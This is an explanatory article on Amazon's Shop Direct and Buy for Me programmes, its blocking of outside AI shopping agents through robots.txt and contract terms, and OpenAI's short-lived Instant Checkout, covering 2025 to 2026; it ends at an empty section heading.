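# Amazon's Shop Direct expansion and its dispute with outside AI shopping agents

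## What Amazon did in October 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

Shop Direct is a programme in which Amazon shows its customers products that it does not sell and links them to the stores that do. Amazon began it in February 2025. On 28 October 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Amazon was expanding the programme to about 250 million products to keep shoppers coming to its own site instead of using other companies' AI agents. An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out a task for its user, in this case finding a product and perhaps paying for it. PYMNTS's *Amazon Expands Shop Direct Catalog to Keep Shoppers Off AI Shopping Agents* (2026) relayed the report the same day.

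The expansion is a reported fact, and shoppers can see some of it because Amazon labels the listings. The Information says Amazon's motive is to hold off outside agents. Amazon instead cites selection. When it opened the programme to more stores in March 2026, it said it aimed to help customers find and buy any product they ask for, even one that only another store carries. Amazon had used much the same terms in April 2025 to introduce Buy for Me, the agent that completes a purchase on another store's website for an Amazon customer.

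These accounts can be reconciled. Amanda Doerr, Amazon's vice president of Core Shopping, told Retail Brew (2026) that a shopping assistant would not be very useful if it covered only one store. One obvious rival to such an assistant is an outside agent that searches many stores, so a company that wanted wider selection and a company that feared agents could well make the same decision. Another rival is Google. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* says Amazon was trying to regain ground in product search. It reports that in a February 2026 survey, 71% of US online adults had used Google in the past month to look for something to buy, and 54% had used Amazon.

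Outside shopping agents were only beginning to appear when Shop Direct started, so fear of them explains the October 2026 enlargement better than it explains the launch. The press has since continued to give outside agents as Amazon's motive. In November 2026 Reuters described an internal Amazon document about a proposed database of nearly every product on sale anywhere, and The Jerusalem Post ran the story under the headline *Amazon plans to own international product data, battle AI shopping agents*.

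### Three ways for an AI to shop

A browser agent uses a store's website much as a person would. It loads a page, uses a model to work out what is on it, clicks or types, and repeats this until the order has gone through. Consumer Reports' *AI News & Marketplace Roundup* names Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Google's Autobrowse as examples. Autobrowse, a Chrome feature, opens a panel beside the page and can work through a task across several sites, such as researching flights and hotels for a trip. Browser agents are attractive because they need no agreement with the store or data from it, since they use pages that already exist for people to read.

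This went badly at first. In early 2026, The Information reported on the browser agents that OpenAI and Google had released the previous spring. Many websites had blocked them as bots, and the agents that got through had struggled to shop accurately.

An assistant can instead work from data that the store supplies. The store sends a product feed, a structured file or data stream with its catalogue, prices and stock, and the assistant uses it to answer the user's questions. When the user decides to buy, the assistant places the order through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's in a fixed format. The assistant doesn't have to work out which button on a web page places the order, but the store must agree to the arrangement and can set conditions. OpenAI's checkout inside ChatGPT worked mainly this way, and Fortune (2025) reported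 that Walmart would let shoppers buy clothes, electronics and packaged food there by pressing a button.

The Information reported that by late February 2026, AI companies had mostly given up on agents that browse retail sites and had turned to checkout inside chatbots, a shift that took less than six months. But in March, OpenAI abruptly pulled back from shopping, which The Information called a U-turn.

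A store can also build its own assistant. Amazon launched one called Rufus in February 2024, which could browse Amazon's site, recommend products and put them in a basket. In May 2026 Amazon replaced it in the United States with Alexa for Shopping, which combines Rufus's product knowledge and the customer's shopping history with Alexa+, the company's general assistant. A store's own assistant can readily access the site, the store's records of price and stock, and the customer's account. Its range of products is limited, but Shop Direct widens the range of Amazon's assistant somewhat, because the programme's products appear there as well as in ordinary search results.

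An outside agent is any agent made by a company other than Amazon, whichever method it uses. One example is Muse, which Meta announced in September 2026. PPC Land reports that Muse can pay with Link, a wallet built by the payments company Stripe, which generates a card for a single transaction so that the store does not receive the shopper's real card details. Amazon has since blocked Muse, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026).

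Buy for Me is harder to classify because it is part of Amazon for the shopper but an outside agent for the store that receives the order. The customer confirms the address, shipping fee, taxes and payment method on an Amazon checkout page, and Amazon's AI then makes the purchase on the other store's website with the customer's encrypted details. The Information noted that Amazon was staying with an approach most other companies had abandoned.

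### How a website recognises and refuses an automated visitor

A store that does not want agents on its pages has several tools, and some of them work only if the agent cooperates.

One is robots.txt, a public file at a fixed address on the site, which lists the pages that automated visitors may fetch. Martijn Koster devised the format in 1994, and Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, set it out as an internet standard. Suppose a store wants to exclude an agent called ShopBot altogether and to keep all other software away from its checkout. Its file would contain these lines:

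```
User-agent: ShopBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
```

An automated visitor looks for the group of lines with its name, ignoring capitalization, and follows the rules in that group. ShopBot finds its name, and the single slash there covers every page on the site. A visitor with any other name uses the group with the asterisk, so it may read the product pages but not the checkout. If an "allow" rule and a "disallow" rule both match an address, the longer one applies because it is more specific. If no group matches the visitor, no rules apply.

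Compliance is up to the visitor, which has to fetch the file, find its own name and follow the rules listed there. If it does none of this, the page still loads. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which are "not a form of access authorization". They advise anyone who needs to control access to use a security measure such as a login, and they warn that naming a page in the file also shows the public where it is.

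It is also unclear how far the file applies to shopping agents. Koster and colleagues define crawlers broadly, as automated clients, but their example is a search engine that follows links to build an index. A browser agent that opens one product page because its user asked for it fits the definition but has little in common with a search engine. Its maker can argue that it is acting as the user's browser, not as a crawler, and the standard does not settle the point.

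ShopBot can also give the store its name in the user-agent string, a line of text that browser software sends with each request to identify itself. If an agent puts its true name there, the store's server can refuse to send the page, even if the agent ignores robots.txt. But the visiting software writes the string, so it can give a false name. WICG's *User-Agent Client Hints*, a draft from a web-standards community group, says that software often hides its identity in the string to get past misguided checks by servers. Chrome on an iPhone, for instance, begins its string with "Mozilla", a name left over from a different browser. If an agent sends Chrome's ordinary string, a server that checks only the string can't distinguish the agent from a person using Chrome.

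API Evangelist, a site about programming interfaces, complains that whether an AI agent may read a site's content now depends on "a string the agent chose". It points to Web Bot Auth, an early-stage effort to let agents prove their identity by signing their requests cryptographically. This would not by itself expose an agent that sends no signature and passes for a person.

Technical blocking works without the visitor's consent. The server checks signs such as the network address a request comes from, the speed and pattern of the clicks, or the answer to a puzzle meant for humans, and withholds the page if they suggest an automated visitor. But a browser agent that runs on the shopper's computer can send requests from the shopper's address and under the shopper's login, which leaves few signs to tell the two apart. A filter strict enough to catch the agent will probably block some people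 as well.

A store can ban automated access in the terms its customers accept. The terms don't block any requests, but if somebody breaks the ban, the store can close the account or sue. Amazon's terms are called its Conditions of Use. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over a browser that could shop for its users, arguing among other things that automated buying violated its terms of service, as ChannelNews' *Amazon Under Fire For Listing Retailers’ Products Without Permission* reported. Terms are stronger than robots.txt in that they can bind a party that would rather ignore them. But the store must first notice the agent and then persuade a court, and the company that made the agent may not have accepted the contract, even though the customer did.

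### Sellers, merchants and what a visit is worth

A seller is a business that sells inside Amazon's marketplace, where it has an account, has accepted Amazon's terms and pays Amazon fees. A merchant sells from its own website and may appear in Shop Direct. Some merchants appeared there without agreeing to it, which became a grievance in January 2026. The merchant handles delivery, returns and customer service, even when Buy for Me placed the order, and it receives the customer's name and address. A firm can be both, with some products in the marketplace and others only on its own website.

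Westmoreland (2026), in *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*, announced that sellers could use their Amazon data inside other AI tools, beginning with Amazon's own Quick and, in a trial version, Anthropic's Claude. Amazon therefore already allows sellers to use some outside AI, through a channel that Amazon built. Its dispute with outside agents concerns software that takes the shopper's place.

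That matters to Amazon because of how it makes money from a visit. It sells goods it has bought itself and keeps the margin, collects fees from sellers on their marketplace sales, and sells advertising. Much of the advertising is paid places among the search results, for which a brand or seller typically pays when a shopper clicks. Fortune put Amazon's expected advertising income for 2025 at almost $70 billion.

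Suppose a shopper searches Amazon for a kettle, clicks on two paid listings, rejects both, and buys a third kettle from an independent seller. Amazon earns two advertising payments and a fee on the sale. It also learns which kettles the shopper viewed and rejected, and the shopper might notice another product, such as a toaster, while browsing.

Suppose instead that the shopper asks an outside agent for the cheapest well-reviewed kettle that can arrive by Thursday. The agent reads the same results page, takes the price, rating and delivery date from each listing, and orders the best match. If it buys on Amazon, Amazon still gets its fee, but the shopper doesn't make the two clicks or see the toaster, and Amazon records only the order. If the agent also checks other stores and buys the kettle for less elsewhere, Amazon loses the fee too.

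Amazon's advertising business is therefore at risk even when Amazon keeps the sale. Fortune reached the same conclusion in 2025 about letting in Perplexity and others. The damage depends on how many people shop through agents and what agents do with paid listings. An agent might click on them, but advertisers would then be paying for clicks from a program, and they probably wouldn't accept that for long.

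Shop Direct matters when the shopper would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The sale takes place on the merchant's site, so Amazon neither makes the sale itself nor collects a marketplace seller's fee. But the shopper still searches on Amazon, sees the advertisements there, and leaves a record of what they wanted. A shopper who can find other stores' kettles on Amazon also has less need for an outside agent to look for them, and Amazon can gain that advantage without detecting or blocking anyone's software.

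## February to November 2025: Shop Direct and Buy for Me begin

On 11 February 2025, Amazon announced the first test of what became Shop Direct, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Mobile Shopping App Features Products From Other Sites*. The test was limited to some US customers using the Amazon Shopping app on iPhones and Android phones. Products from other sites appeared under the words "Shop brand sites directly". Amazon was using the name Shop Direct by January 2026.

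At this stage Amazon showed the listings only when somebody searched for a particular brand or product, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Ups the Search Ante by Adding Products Not Sold on Amazon.com*. A shopper who searched for a luggage maker would see whatever Amazon stocked from that maker, along with a few products available only on the maker's own website. If the shopper chose one of those, Amazon told them they were leaving its store and opened the maker's website in a browser inside the app. The merchant then handled the payment and the order, according to Customer Experience Dive.

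EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sends Shoppers to Brands’ Own Websites from Its Shopping App* quoted Amazon telling shoppers that it passed no information about them to the merchant, and telling merchants that it did not collect data on what shoppers did on their sites. Merchants had to trust Amazon on this because the browser was part of its app. Amazon regularly refreshed product details and prices from merchants' websites, but warned that a price might have changed since the last refresh. An outdated price does little harm with a plain link, since the shopper sees the current price before paying.

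Rajiv Mehta, Amazon's vice president of search and conversational shopping, said the company wanted to bring more selection and more brands into its search results. He added that "customers have many options for where to shop". Amazon still preferred to have the goods in its own store. On a page for merchants quoted by Retail TouchPoints, it called products sold directly on Amazon "the best customer experience" and presented the new listings as another way for customers to discover a brand. Merchants could email Amazon to ask to join or to stay out.

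Buy for Me followed on 3 April 2025. It was also a test, open to some US customers in the app and covering a limited number of stores and products. Amazon put it in the same part of the search results, so some listings there had only a link to the merchant's website and others also had a Buy for Me button. Oliver Messenger, Amazon's shopping director, again cited selection and promised merchants "seamless conversion", a retail term for having fewer people drop out between seeing a product and paying for it. Both features stayed in testing for the rest of the year.

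### One order, from search to return

If a shopper searches the app for "Calpak backpack", one of Amazon's suggested searches for Buy for Me, the results show bags from Amazon and its sellers and, in a separate section, a backpack from Calpak's own website. A label shows that the backpack comes from another store. At this point, only Amazon knows about the shopper and the search.

Tapping the listing opens a product page inside Amazon's app. If the shopper reads it and loses interest, Calpak records no visit, but Amazon can learn that someone considered the bag. Merchants told Modern Retail that such listings could resemble ordinary Amazon product pages and give the impression that the brand sold on Amazon (*Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products*, 2026).

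Either Calpak or Amazon may be responsible for a mistake on this page. In *Amazon's "Buy For Me" Agentic AI Sparks Backlash*, Morton quoted Amazon's answers to merchants' questions. Amazon said that merchants controlled prices and images, because it made the listings from public information on their sites, but that it might modify titles and descriptions. So if Calpak posts the wrong price, Amazon will copy it. Amazon is at fault if it rewrites the description badly or keeps an old price, although Calpak will probably get the complaint.

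The shopper then taps Buy for Me and reaches an Amazon checkout page. Christoffel, in *Amazon’s new ‘Buy for me’ feature is a wild AI innovation*, quoted Amazon's help text, which describes the amount on this page as an "estimated total" of the item price, shipping and taxes. The merchant's own checkout will set the actual amount. The shopper confirms the estimate, delivery address and payment method before Calpak knows anything about the order.

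*How Amazon’s Buy for Me Works*, by ZonWizard, a company that sells software to Amazon sellers, describes a price rule missing from Amazon's announcement. ZonWizard reported that the shopper's authorisation covered a difference of up to $10 from the estimated price, and that Amazon asked again if the difference was larger. If the estimate was $90, a Calpak order that came to $97 at checkout would go through, but one that came to $105 would need the shopper's approval. ZonWizard also reported that each order could contain only one item.

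Next, Amazon's agent goes to Calpak's website and fills in the checkout form. Calpak receives the shopper's name, address and payment details, a phone number, and an email address that Amazon created for this one order. Merchants could recognise these orders because the email addresses ended in "buyforme.amazon". The shopper does not see Calpak's checkout page or any offer or warning on it.

Under Amazon's terms for the service, the shopper buys the backpack from Calpak, just as if the shopper had filled in the form. EcommerceBytes' *Shoppers Can Use Amazon App to Buy on Brands’ Websites* quoted the terms, in which Amazon wrote that "we are acting as your agent" and that it never holds title to the goods. "Agent" here is the legal term for a party that acts on another's behalf, not a reference to AI.

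Amazon's agent could not enter discount codes, however, and the purchase earned no points in the merchant's loyalty programme. The order also did not appear in the shopper's account with the merchant, which suggests that the agent checked out as a guest. That would fit with Amazon's statement that it cannot see a customer's previous or separate orders from other stores.

Calpak sends its confirmation to the special email address. It has the buyer's name and postal address but not the buyer's own email address. Amazon said in EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Scrapes Listings, Places Orders on Indie Seller Stores* that it forwards the merchant's messages to the customer and sends the customer's replies back. Amazon said this relay might reduce duplicate promotional emails. The shopper can also follow the order in the Amazon app, because Amazon receives the order information from the merchant's website.

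The relay did not always work well. Morton quoted an anonymous merchant on Reddit who had received eight of these orders in a month and said that half of the customers had phoned to ask for tracking, although their parcels were already on the way. The merchant suspected that the special addresses did not work with shipping notices from Shopify, whose software ran the store. This is only one account, but the problem is plausible because the merchant has to reach the customer through an address that another company runs.

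Calpak handles delivery and returns, so Amazon's return policy does not apply, nor does its A-to-z Guarantee, which protects people who buy from Amazon's sellers. If the bag arrives torn, the shopper must go to Calpak, even though they found the bag, approved the purchase and can track the order in Amazon's app.

Responsibility is less clear when the agent itself makes a mistake, such as choosing the wrong colour. Amazon described itself as the shopper's agent, so the shopper might reasonably hold Amazon responsible. But the merchant has the money and handles returns, and Amazon told customers to contact the merchant with any questions about an order. Amazon said it checked that items were in stock and prices were accurate, but merchants reported orders for goods they no longer had, which they had to cancel and refund.

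A merchant can also lose a sale after shipping the goods if the shopper disputes the payment and the card company takes it back, which is called a chargeback. Another merchant on Reddit, whom Morton also quoted, had received about a dozen Buy for Me orders before blocking them, and 28% of them, only three or four orders, had ended in chargebacks. The merchant thought disputes were more likely because the shopper's card was charged on the merchant's site. Presumably, a shopper who remembers buying from Amazon may not recognise another store's name on the statement.

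### How the plain link differs

With the plain link, the shopper would have gone to Calpak's website and paid there. Calpak would have seen the visit even if it ended without a sale. The shopper could have entered a discount code, logged in to collect points, and given a real email address. They would have seen the current price before paying, even if Amazon's listing was out of date, and ordering the wrong colour would have been their own mistake.

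Amazon also learns much less from the link than from Buy for Me. Amazon says it does not track what the shopper does on the merchant's site, so it knows that somebody wanted the backpack but not whether they bought it. With Buy for Me, it knows the item, the price and the buyer. This transaction information could help Amazon decide which backpacks to stock, but it told merchants that it prohibited using it in decisions about sourcing, stock levels and prices in its own store, including for its own-brand products.

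The promise covers what a merchant would probably fear most, that Amazon will see a product selling well and then offer a cheaper version. Marieke van Bruggen, an early critic quoted by EcommerceBytes, alleged that Amazon wanted the data for both merchandising and targeted advertising. Van Bruggen offered no evidence of such use, but the promise does not mention advertising and so would not rule it out. The promise also concerns purchases, and Amazon sees the searches and taps that precede them however the shopper buys.

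### What Amazon disclosed about the technology

Buy for Me runs on Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers software developers a choice of large AI models. Amazon said that its own Nova models and the Claude models made by the AI company Anthropic supported the purchase "from start to finish". Encryption prevents an outsider who intercepts the customer's details from reading them, but the merchant can still read them because it needs the name and address to send the parcel.

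Amazon disclosed little else at launch. It did not say which versions of the models it used or how it divided the work between them. It also did not say whether the agent worked from a picture of the checkout page, the code behind it, or instructions engineers had written for each store. These methods fail in different ways. For example, instructions written for one store can break when the store moves a button, while a model that interprets the page each time may handle the move but misread something else.

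Amazon also did not say how the agent identified itself to a merchant's website. Merchants could tell where an order came from by its special email address, but only once the agent had reached the checkout. To refuse the agent earlier, a merchant would need to recognise it from its user-agent string or some other sign. The omission mattered more in 2026, when people compared Buy for Me with the rules Amazon had set for outside agents.

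Amazon did not say how often the agent completed an order, how long it took, or whether employees stepped in when it got stuck. EcommerceBytes reported that the technology news site TechCrunch was sceptical at the time because the other companies' shopping agents it had tried were often slow and often stalled partway. Without a completion rate, outsiders could not tell whether Buy for Me did better.

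### From 65,000 products to half a million, with no commission

Buy for Me began with 65,000 products. On 18 November 2025 (PPC Land, 2025), Amazon announced that the number had passed half a million, nearly eight times as many in seven and a half months. By then shoppers could also find the products through Rufus. Amazon could make listings from public web pages without first getting each store's agreement, which helps explain both the rapid growth and why merchants objected a few weeks later.

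Buy for Me's half a million products were still a small number compared with Amazon's own range. Amazon said it carried 300 million items with free Prime delivery alone, or about 600 for every product in Buy for Me. Amazon reported a "positive customer response" but did not say how many orders the agent had placed. Amanda Stewart, who runs the children's clothing company Mochi Kids, told Modern Retail in January 2026 that the programme had listed her company's catalogue of 4,000 products and had brought in around 16 orders since November. Other stores may have done much better.

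Amazon told Engadget that it received no commission on those sales, but did not say whether it would take one later (*Amazon's 'Buy for Me' AI will purchase stuff from third-party websites*, 2025). Merchants also paid no fee to take part, though EcommerceBytes reported that Amazon qualified this with "right now". Amazon therefore paid for the computing behind each order and earned no direct revenue from it.

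Amazon could accept that cost in a test if it expected to charge later, or if it wanted to keep showing ads to people who would otherwise have searched on Google. EcommerceBytes had pointed to this concern about Google in February. Amazon's advertising revenue rose from $46.9 billion in 2023 to $56.2 billion in 2024.

### What the dates imply about the motive

Shop Direct and Buy for Me both came before Amazon's public disputes over outside agents, so Amazon cannot have built either feature in response to them. Amazon sent its legal demand to Perplexity on 4 November 2025, almost nine months after the February test and seven months after the launch of Buy for Me. Meta announced Muse in September 2026.

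Most trade coverage in early 2025 treated Google as Amazon's rival. Retail TouchPoints described the February test as part of a competition over where people start their searches. In April, Chain Store Age's *Amazon provides more details on Google-like 'Buy for Me' feature* described the feature as a step towards a search platform like Google's. TechCrunch also mentioned the Chinese shopping apps Temu and Shein. It compared the February test to the film *Miracle on 34th Street*, in which a department-store Santa sends customers to other shops and wins their goodwill for the store.

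The design of the February test supports the Google explanation. The test served shoppers who already knew which brand they wanted and sent them to the brand's website to buy. These shoppers could easily have used a search engine instead. They had much less need of an agent to compare products, and the link would not have saved them the work of checking out.

Amazon may still have been thinking about agents before it had a dispute with any particular company. On 6 February 2025, five days before the test, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed Rufus on an earnings call and predicted more competition among AI shopping assistants, according to PYMNTS. PYMNTS did not report that he connected this with the new listings. The argument is stronger for Buy for Me, which is itself a shopping agent. IADS's *Amazon ‘Buy For Me’ is the latest entrant* (2025), a summary of an April article in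 Forbes, placed it in an "AI shopping agent race" and said it was meant to keep Amazon the place where consumers shop first.

None of this contradicts The Information's account of October 2026, which concerns the decision to expand the programme. Amazon could have started listing other stores' products to keep shoppers from searching for brands on Google, and later found that the listings also gave people less reason to use an outside agent.

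## From July 2025: Amazon closes its site to outside agents while other retailers make agreements with AI companies

Amazon had rules for outside agents before anyone reported that it was excluding them. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), last updated on 30 May that year, has a section on agents, which it defines as software or services that act for somebody with at least some autonomy. An agent must identify itself in the user-agent string of every request, in the form "Agent/[agent name]". It must not imitate how a person types or moves between pages, or solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from computers. It must answer truthfully if the site asks whether it is a computer, and it must stay off the site if Amazon has told it to.

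These contract terms cover both reading and buying, because they apply to any use of Amazon's services. Amazon also reserves the right to limit agents by technical means at its sole discretion. Complying therefore gains an agent little, since Amazon can easily block it once it identifies itself. An agent that hides its identity may get in, but its user then breaks the contract.

### The names in robots.txt

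Amazon also used robots.txt to exclude specific bots, as it had done at least once before shopping agents existed. PPC Land's *Amazon blocks AI bots from major tech companies amid commerce battle* lists Amazon among the large sites that excluded GPTBot within two weeks of OpenAI announcing it on 7 August 2023. GPTBot collects text for training OpenAI's models, so that rule concerned crawling, not buying.

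On 30 July 2025, The Information reported that Amazon had changed its site's code to keep out new Google agents and had taken similar steps against Perplexity, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Updates Code to Keep Out Google AI Shopping Tools*. MediaPost's *Amazon, Shopify Seen Using Code To Block AI Agents* explained that the code was a list in robots.txt, which made it a request that agents could ignore. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) identified the Google agent as Project Mariner, an experimental browser agent. Mariner could click and fill in forms, so the rule would stop it from making purchases as well as reading pages, if Google obeyed.

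Modern Retail reported on 21 August that Amazon had asked a further batch of crawlers not to collect its data. AdExchanger's *Amazon Gets Scraped, Too; LinkedIn Loves Video* (2025) named the operators as Facebook, TikTok, Google, Huawei, Mistral, Ai2 and Webz.io. Juozas Kaziukėnas, the independent analyst who spotted the change, thought it came too late to keep Amazon's data out of AI training, because existing datasets contained it.

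In November 2025 Amazon blocked two more OpenAI crawlers, a change that affected shoppers more directly. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI's ChatGPT web crawlers* (2025) describes ChatGPT-User as fetching live pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question, and OAI-SearchBot as the crawler behind its search engine. Both gather information but don't place orders. Modern Retail reported the change on 21 November, three days before ChatGPT's Shopping Research tool launched, although TechRadar's *Amazon blocks ChatGPT's new shopping agent* presented it as following the launch.

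There is some evidence that buying stopped too. In TechRadar's *I tried to get ChatGPT Agent (and Gemini) to shop on Amazon*, a reporter asked ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites, to buy dental chews for a puppy, but it could do nothing on Amazon. Amazon's servers may have refused it, or OpenAI may have decided to respect Amazon's wishes. There is clearer evidence of a technical block on Meta's Muse, which got a pop-up window in September 2026 saying it had no authorisation.

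Meanwhile, Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* added a contract requirement that sellers' automated tools identify themselves, follow a new Agent Policy and stop if Amazon asks. The requirement covers software that sellers use to run their businesses, not shopping agents. Sellers who replied to the notice were unsure what it covered, and one asked whether it applied to the program that fetched new orders and sent back tracking numbers.

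Amazon's May 2025 agent terms still applied to customers in August 2026. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements* recorded the same requirements on 11 August, and Amazon announced no changes to them when it revised the document containing them three days later. Under that revision, a dispute between Amazon and a customer over an agent would now generally go to a private arbitrator, whose decision would set no precedent, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026). Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, by contrast, will produce a public ruling.

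### What exclusion costs

In July 2025, The Information searched for Amazon products in Perplexity and ChatGPT and got results from other retailers but no direct links to Amazon's listings. PYMNTS got the same result when it tried. After the November change, ChatGPT could no longer read Amazon's product pages, prices or reviews, according to TechRadar. Modern Retail's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT shopping tool promises ‘in-depth’ research* (2025) reported that Shopping Research launched without Amazon's products. OpenAI's economists estimated that ChatGPT receives around 50 million shopping questions a day.

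Amazon's decision also hurts sellers, especially those that sell only on Amazon. Suppose a company sells its kettle only there. ChatGPT may have information about the kettle from reviews elsewhere, but it can't check the current price or whether the kettle is in stock, so it will probably recommend one that it can check. If the company also sells from its own website, ChatGPT can send buyers there, and the company avoids Amazon's fee on those sales.

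The lost traffic was still small in late 2025, judging by Walmart's figures. Modern Retail cited data from the web analytics company Similarweb suggesting that ChatGPT supplied about 36% of Walmart's referral traffic (visits through links on other sites), up from 20% a few months earlier. But referrals made up less than 5% of all visits, so ChatGPT accounted for less than 2%.

Amazon's advertising business shows no obvious damage either. Its revenue reached $19.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land, 26% more than a year before. That figure doesn't measure how many people asked a chatbot first and bought from another store, but it suggests that Amazon had time to wait.

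### How other retailers sold through ChatGPT

Shopify, whose software runs millions of independent online stores, restricted agents in the same month as Amazon but let developers use its Checkout Kit instead. It added a notice to the stores' robots.txt files prohibiting any automated purchase "without a final review step", as reproduced in Shopifreaks' *Shopify & Amazon block agentic AI bots and begin the war* (2025). The notice named no AI companies, so any developer who accepted the conditions could take part. Walmart and eBay had made no comparable changes when Modern Retail checked their robots.txt files that August, though Practical Ecommerce's *Why Marketplaces Block AI Shopping Agents* later described eBay as moving, like Amazon, to stop independent agents from completing purchases.

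On 29 September 2025, OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) introduced Instant Checkout, a formal arrangement for retailers to sell through ChatGPT, beginning with US sellers on Etsy. OpenAI said over a million Shopify merchants would follow. Walmart joined next, and in November Target announced its own app inside ChatGPT.

Suppose a shopper asked ChatGPT for a gift for someone who loves ceramics, and it showed a vase from a store that had joined. The shopper tapped "Buy" and confirmed the order, address and payment method. ChatGPT then sent the details to the store's system using the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard OpenAI had developed with Stripe. It sent the payment as a token, an encrypted code that worked only for that store and amount. The store could accept or decline the order. If it accepted, it charged the shopper through its usual payment company, shipped the vase, handled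 any return and paid a small fee on the sale.

The store had more control than a merchant has under Buy for Me. It had chosen to take part, and it could turn down an order before taking any money if it no longer had the vase. Amazon's agent fills in a public checkout form, and some merchants only found out about the programme when the orders came in.

OpenAI said that it gave no preference to products with Instant Checkout. But it also said that when several stores sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked the stores partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout. A store could reasonably conclude that it would do better by joining.

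### Why developers preferred an interface to a browser

The Information reported that browser agents get blocked and make mistakes, and an interface should ease both problems. The store knows who is sending the request and has no reason to refuse it. A product feed also has a field for the price, while a browser agent has to pick the price out from several numbers on a page.

Few stores joined, although OpenAI told those already using Stripe that they could enable these payments with as little as one line of code. In March 2026, Shopify's president said that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*.

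The competing standards may also have discouraged some stores. Google has its own standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol. Forrester's *Agentic Payments In B2C Commerce* called Google's and OpenAI's protocols the front-runners because of their audiences, which it put at 750 million people a month for Google's Gemini app and 900 million a week for ChatGPT. A retailer that wanted to reach both would have to support two systems.

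### The retreat from Instant Checkout

OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester, a little over five months after launching it. People were researching products in ChatGPT but buying them elsewhere. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026) reported that Walmart found its conversion rate, the share of shoppers who buy, was three times lower for products sold inside the chatbot than for those that required a click through to its website. This wasn't a controlled test, and the two groups of products may have differed. Etsy also told Modern Retail that it had not seen a large volume of sales.

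Part of the trouble was Instant Checkout's design. It launched with support for only one item per order, and Daniel Danker, who leads Walmart's work on AI products, said customers feared receiving five boxes when they wanted one. Some already had other things in their Walmart basket and didn't want to pay separately. An executive at another large retailer had said in October 2025 that the feature would also need live stock levels, coupons, loyalty points and store pick-up. Modern Retail wrote that the feature never got them. Using an interface had given agents access to the store, but Instant Checkout was worse than the store's own checkout.

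OpenAI conceded much of this. *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (24 March 2026) said that the first version had not been flexible enough and that merchants would now use their own checkouts. OpenAI kept the product feeds. Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair were already supplying their catalogues, and Shopify was sending its merchants' product data without the merchants having to do anything. A ChatGPT user who chose a Shopify merchant's product would now pay on the merchant's site, in a browser inside the app.

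Shop Direct's plain link works almost exactly the same way, with Amazon in ChatGPT's place. OpenAI had tried to handle both the search and the purchase but had fallen back to handling only the search, while Amazon was still attempting both.

Retailers that wanted more than a link could build an app inside ChatGPT. Walmart's app lets customers connect their Walmart accounts, use its loyalty programme and pay through Walmart. These apps also began slowly. By the end of March there were more than 300, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) reported that they were hard to find and that hesitant partner companies had limited what the apps could do. Instacart, a grocery delivery company with such an app, told Modern Retail that only a very small percentage of its orders came directly from AI agents.

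Target warned its customers about its coming partnership with Google's Gemini, according to Parisi (2026), whose article covers retailers' worries about fraud, reliability and lost advertising.

Meanwhile, Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported in November that Meta, OpenAI and other AI companies were releasing browser agents that shop for their users. Some retail sites accepted them, while others, including Amazon, blocked them.

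### The retailer's choice

The argument for keeping agents out is mostly about who controls the customer relationship. Marshal Cohen, an adviser at the market research company Circana, told Modern Retail that a retailer wants the chance to show shoppers its other products. If an agent buys one item and leaves, the retailer only restocks something the shopper has run out of. Amazon has more to lose than most retailers because it also sells the advertising around those other products. It also has less need for agents to bring it shoppers, since 90% of its shoppers begin their searches on Amazon, according to Modern Retail.

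Amazon's public reasons for blocking outside agents concern shoppers. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, complained in autumn 2025 that many shopping agents got prices, delivery times and stock wrong. The complaint is plausible, but Amazon's policy makes the problem worse, because agents barred from reading its pages have to rely on old or second-hand information. Amazon was also not among the retailers that OpenAI named as supplying a product feed.

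The argument for cooperating is that customers may start shopping in chatbots whatever the retailer does. Chandhu Nair, who is responsible for AI at the home improvement chain Lowe's, did not expect an immediate rise in sales from ChatGPT but wanted Lowe's to be there when customers arrived. Since March 2026, cooperating has required fairly little of retailers, because they supply a feed and keep their own checkout. Etsy, despite its disappointing sales, said that ChatGPT's recommendations were bringing visitors to its site.

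MediaPost quoted an employee of the advertising company Criteo who thought Amazon was repeating the music industry's mistake and that agents would send people to other stores. That could happen, but by spring 2026 the retailers that cooperated had gained some visitors and few sales, so Amazon had little reason to hurry. The choice looks different for a store that most people reach through a search engine, since it already depends on another company for customers and loses little by adding ChatGPT.

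Jassy said in the same autumn that Amazon was talking to makers of outside agents and expected to find ways to partner with them. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Amazon announced a partnership in which Amazon would invest $50 billion. Forrester speculated that Instant Checkout might return as an Amazon buy button. Yet in September TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon was still working to keep OpenAI's agents out of its store.

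## January to March 2026: merchants object, and Amazon opens product feeds

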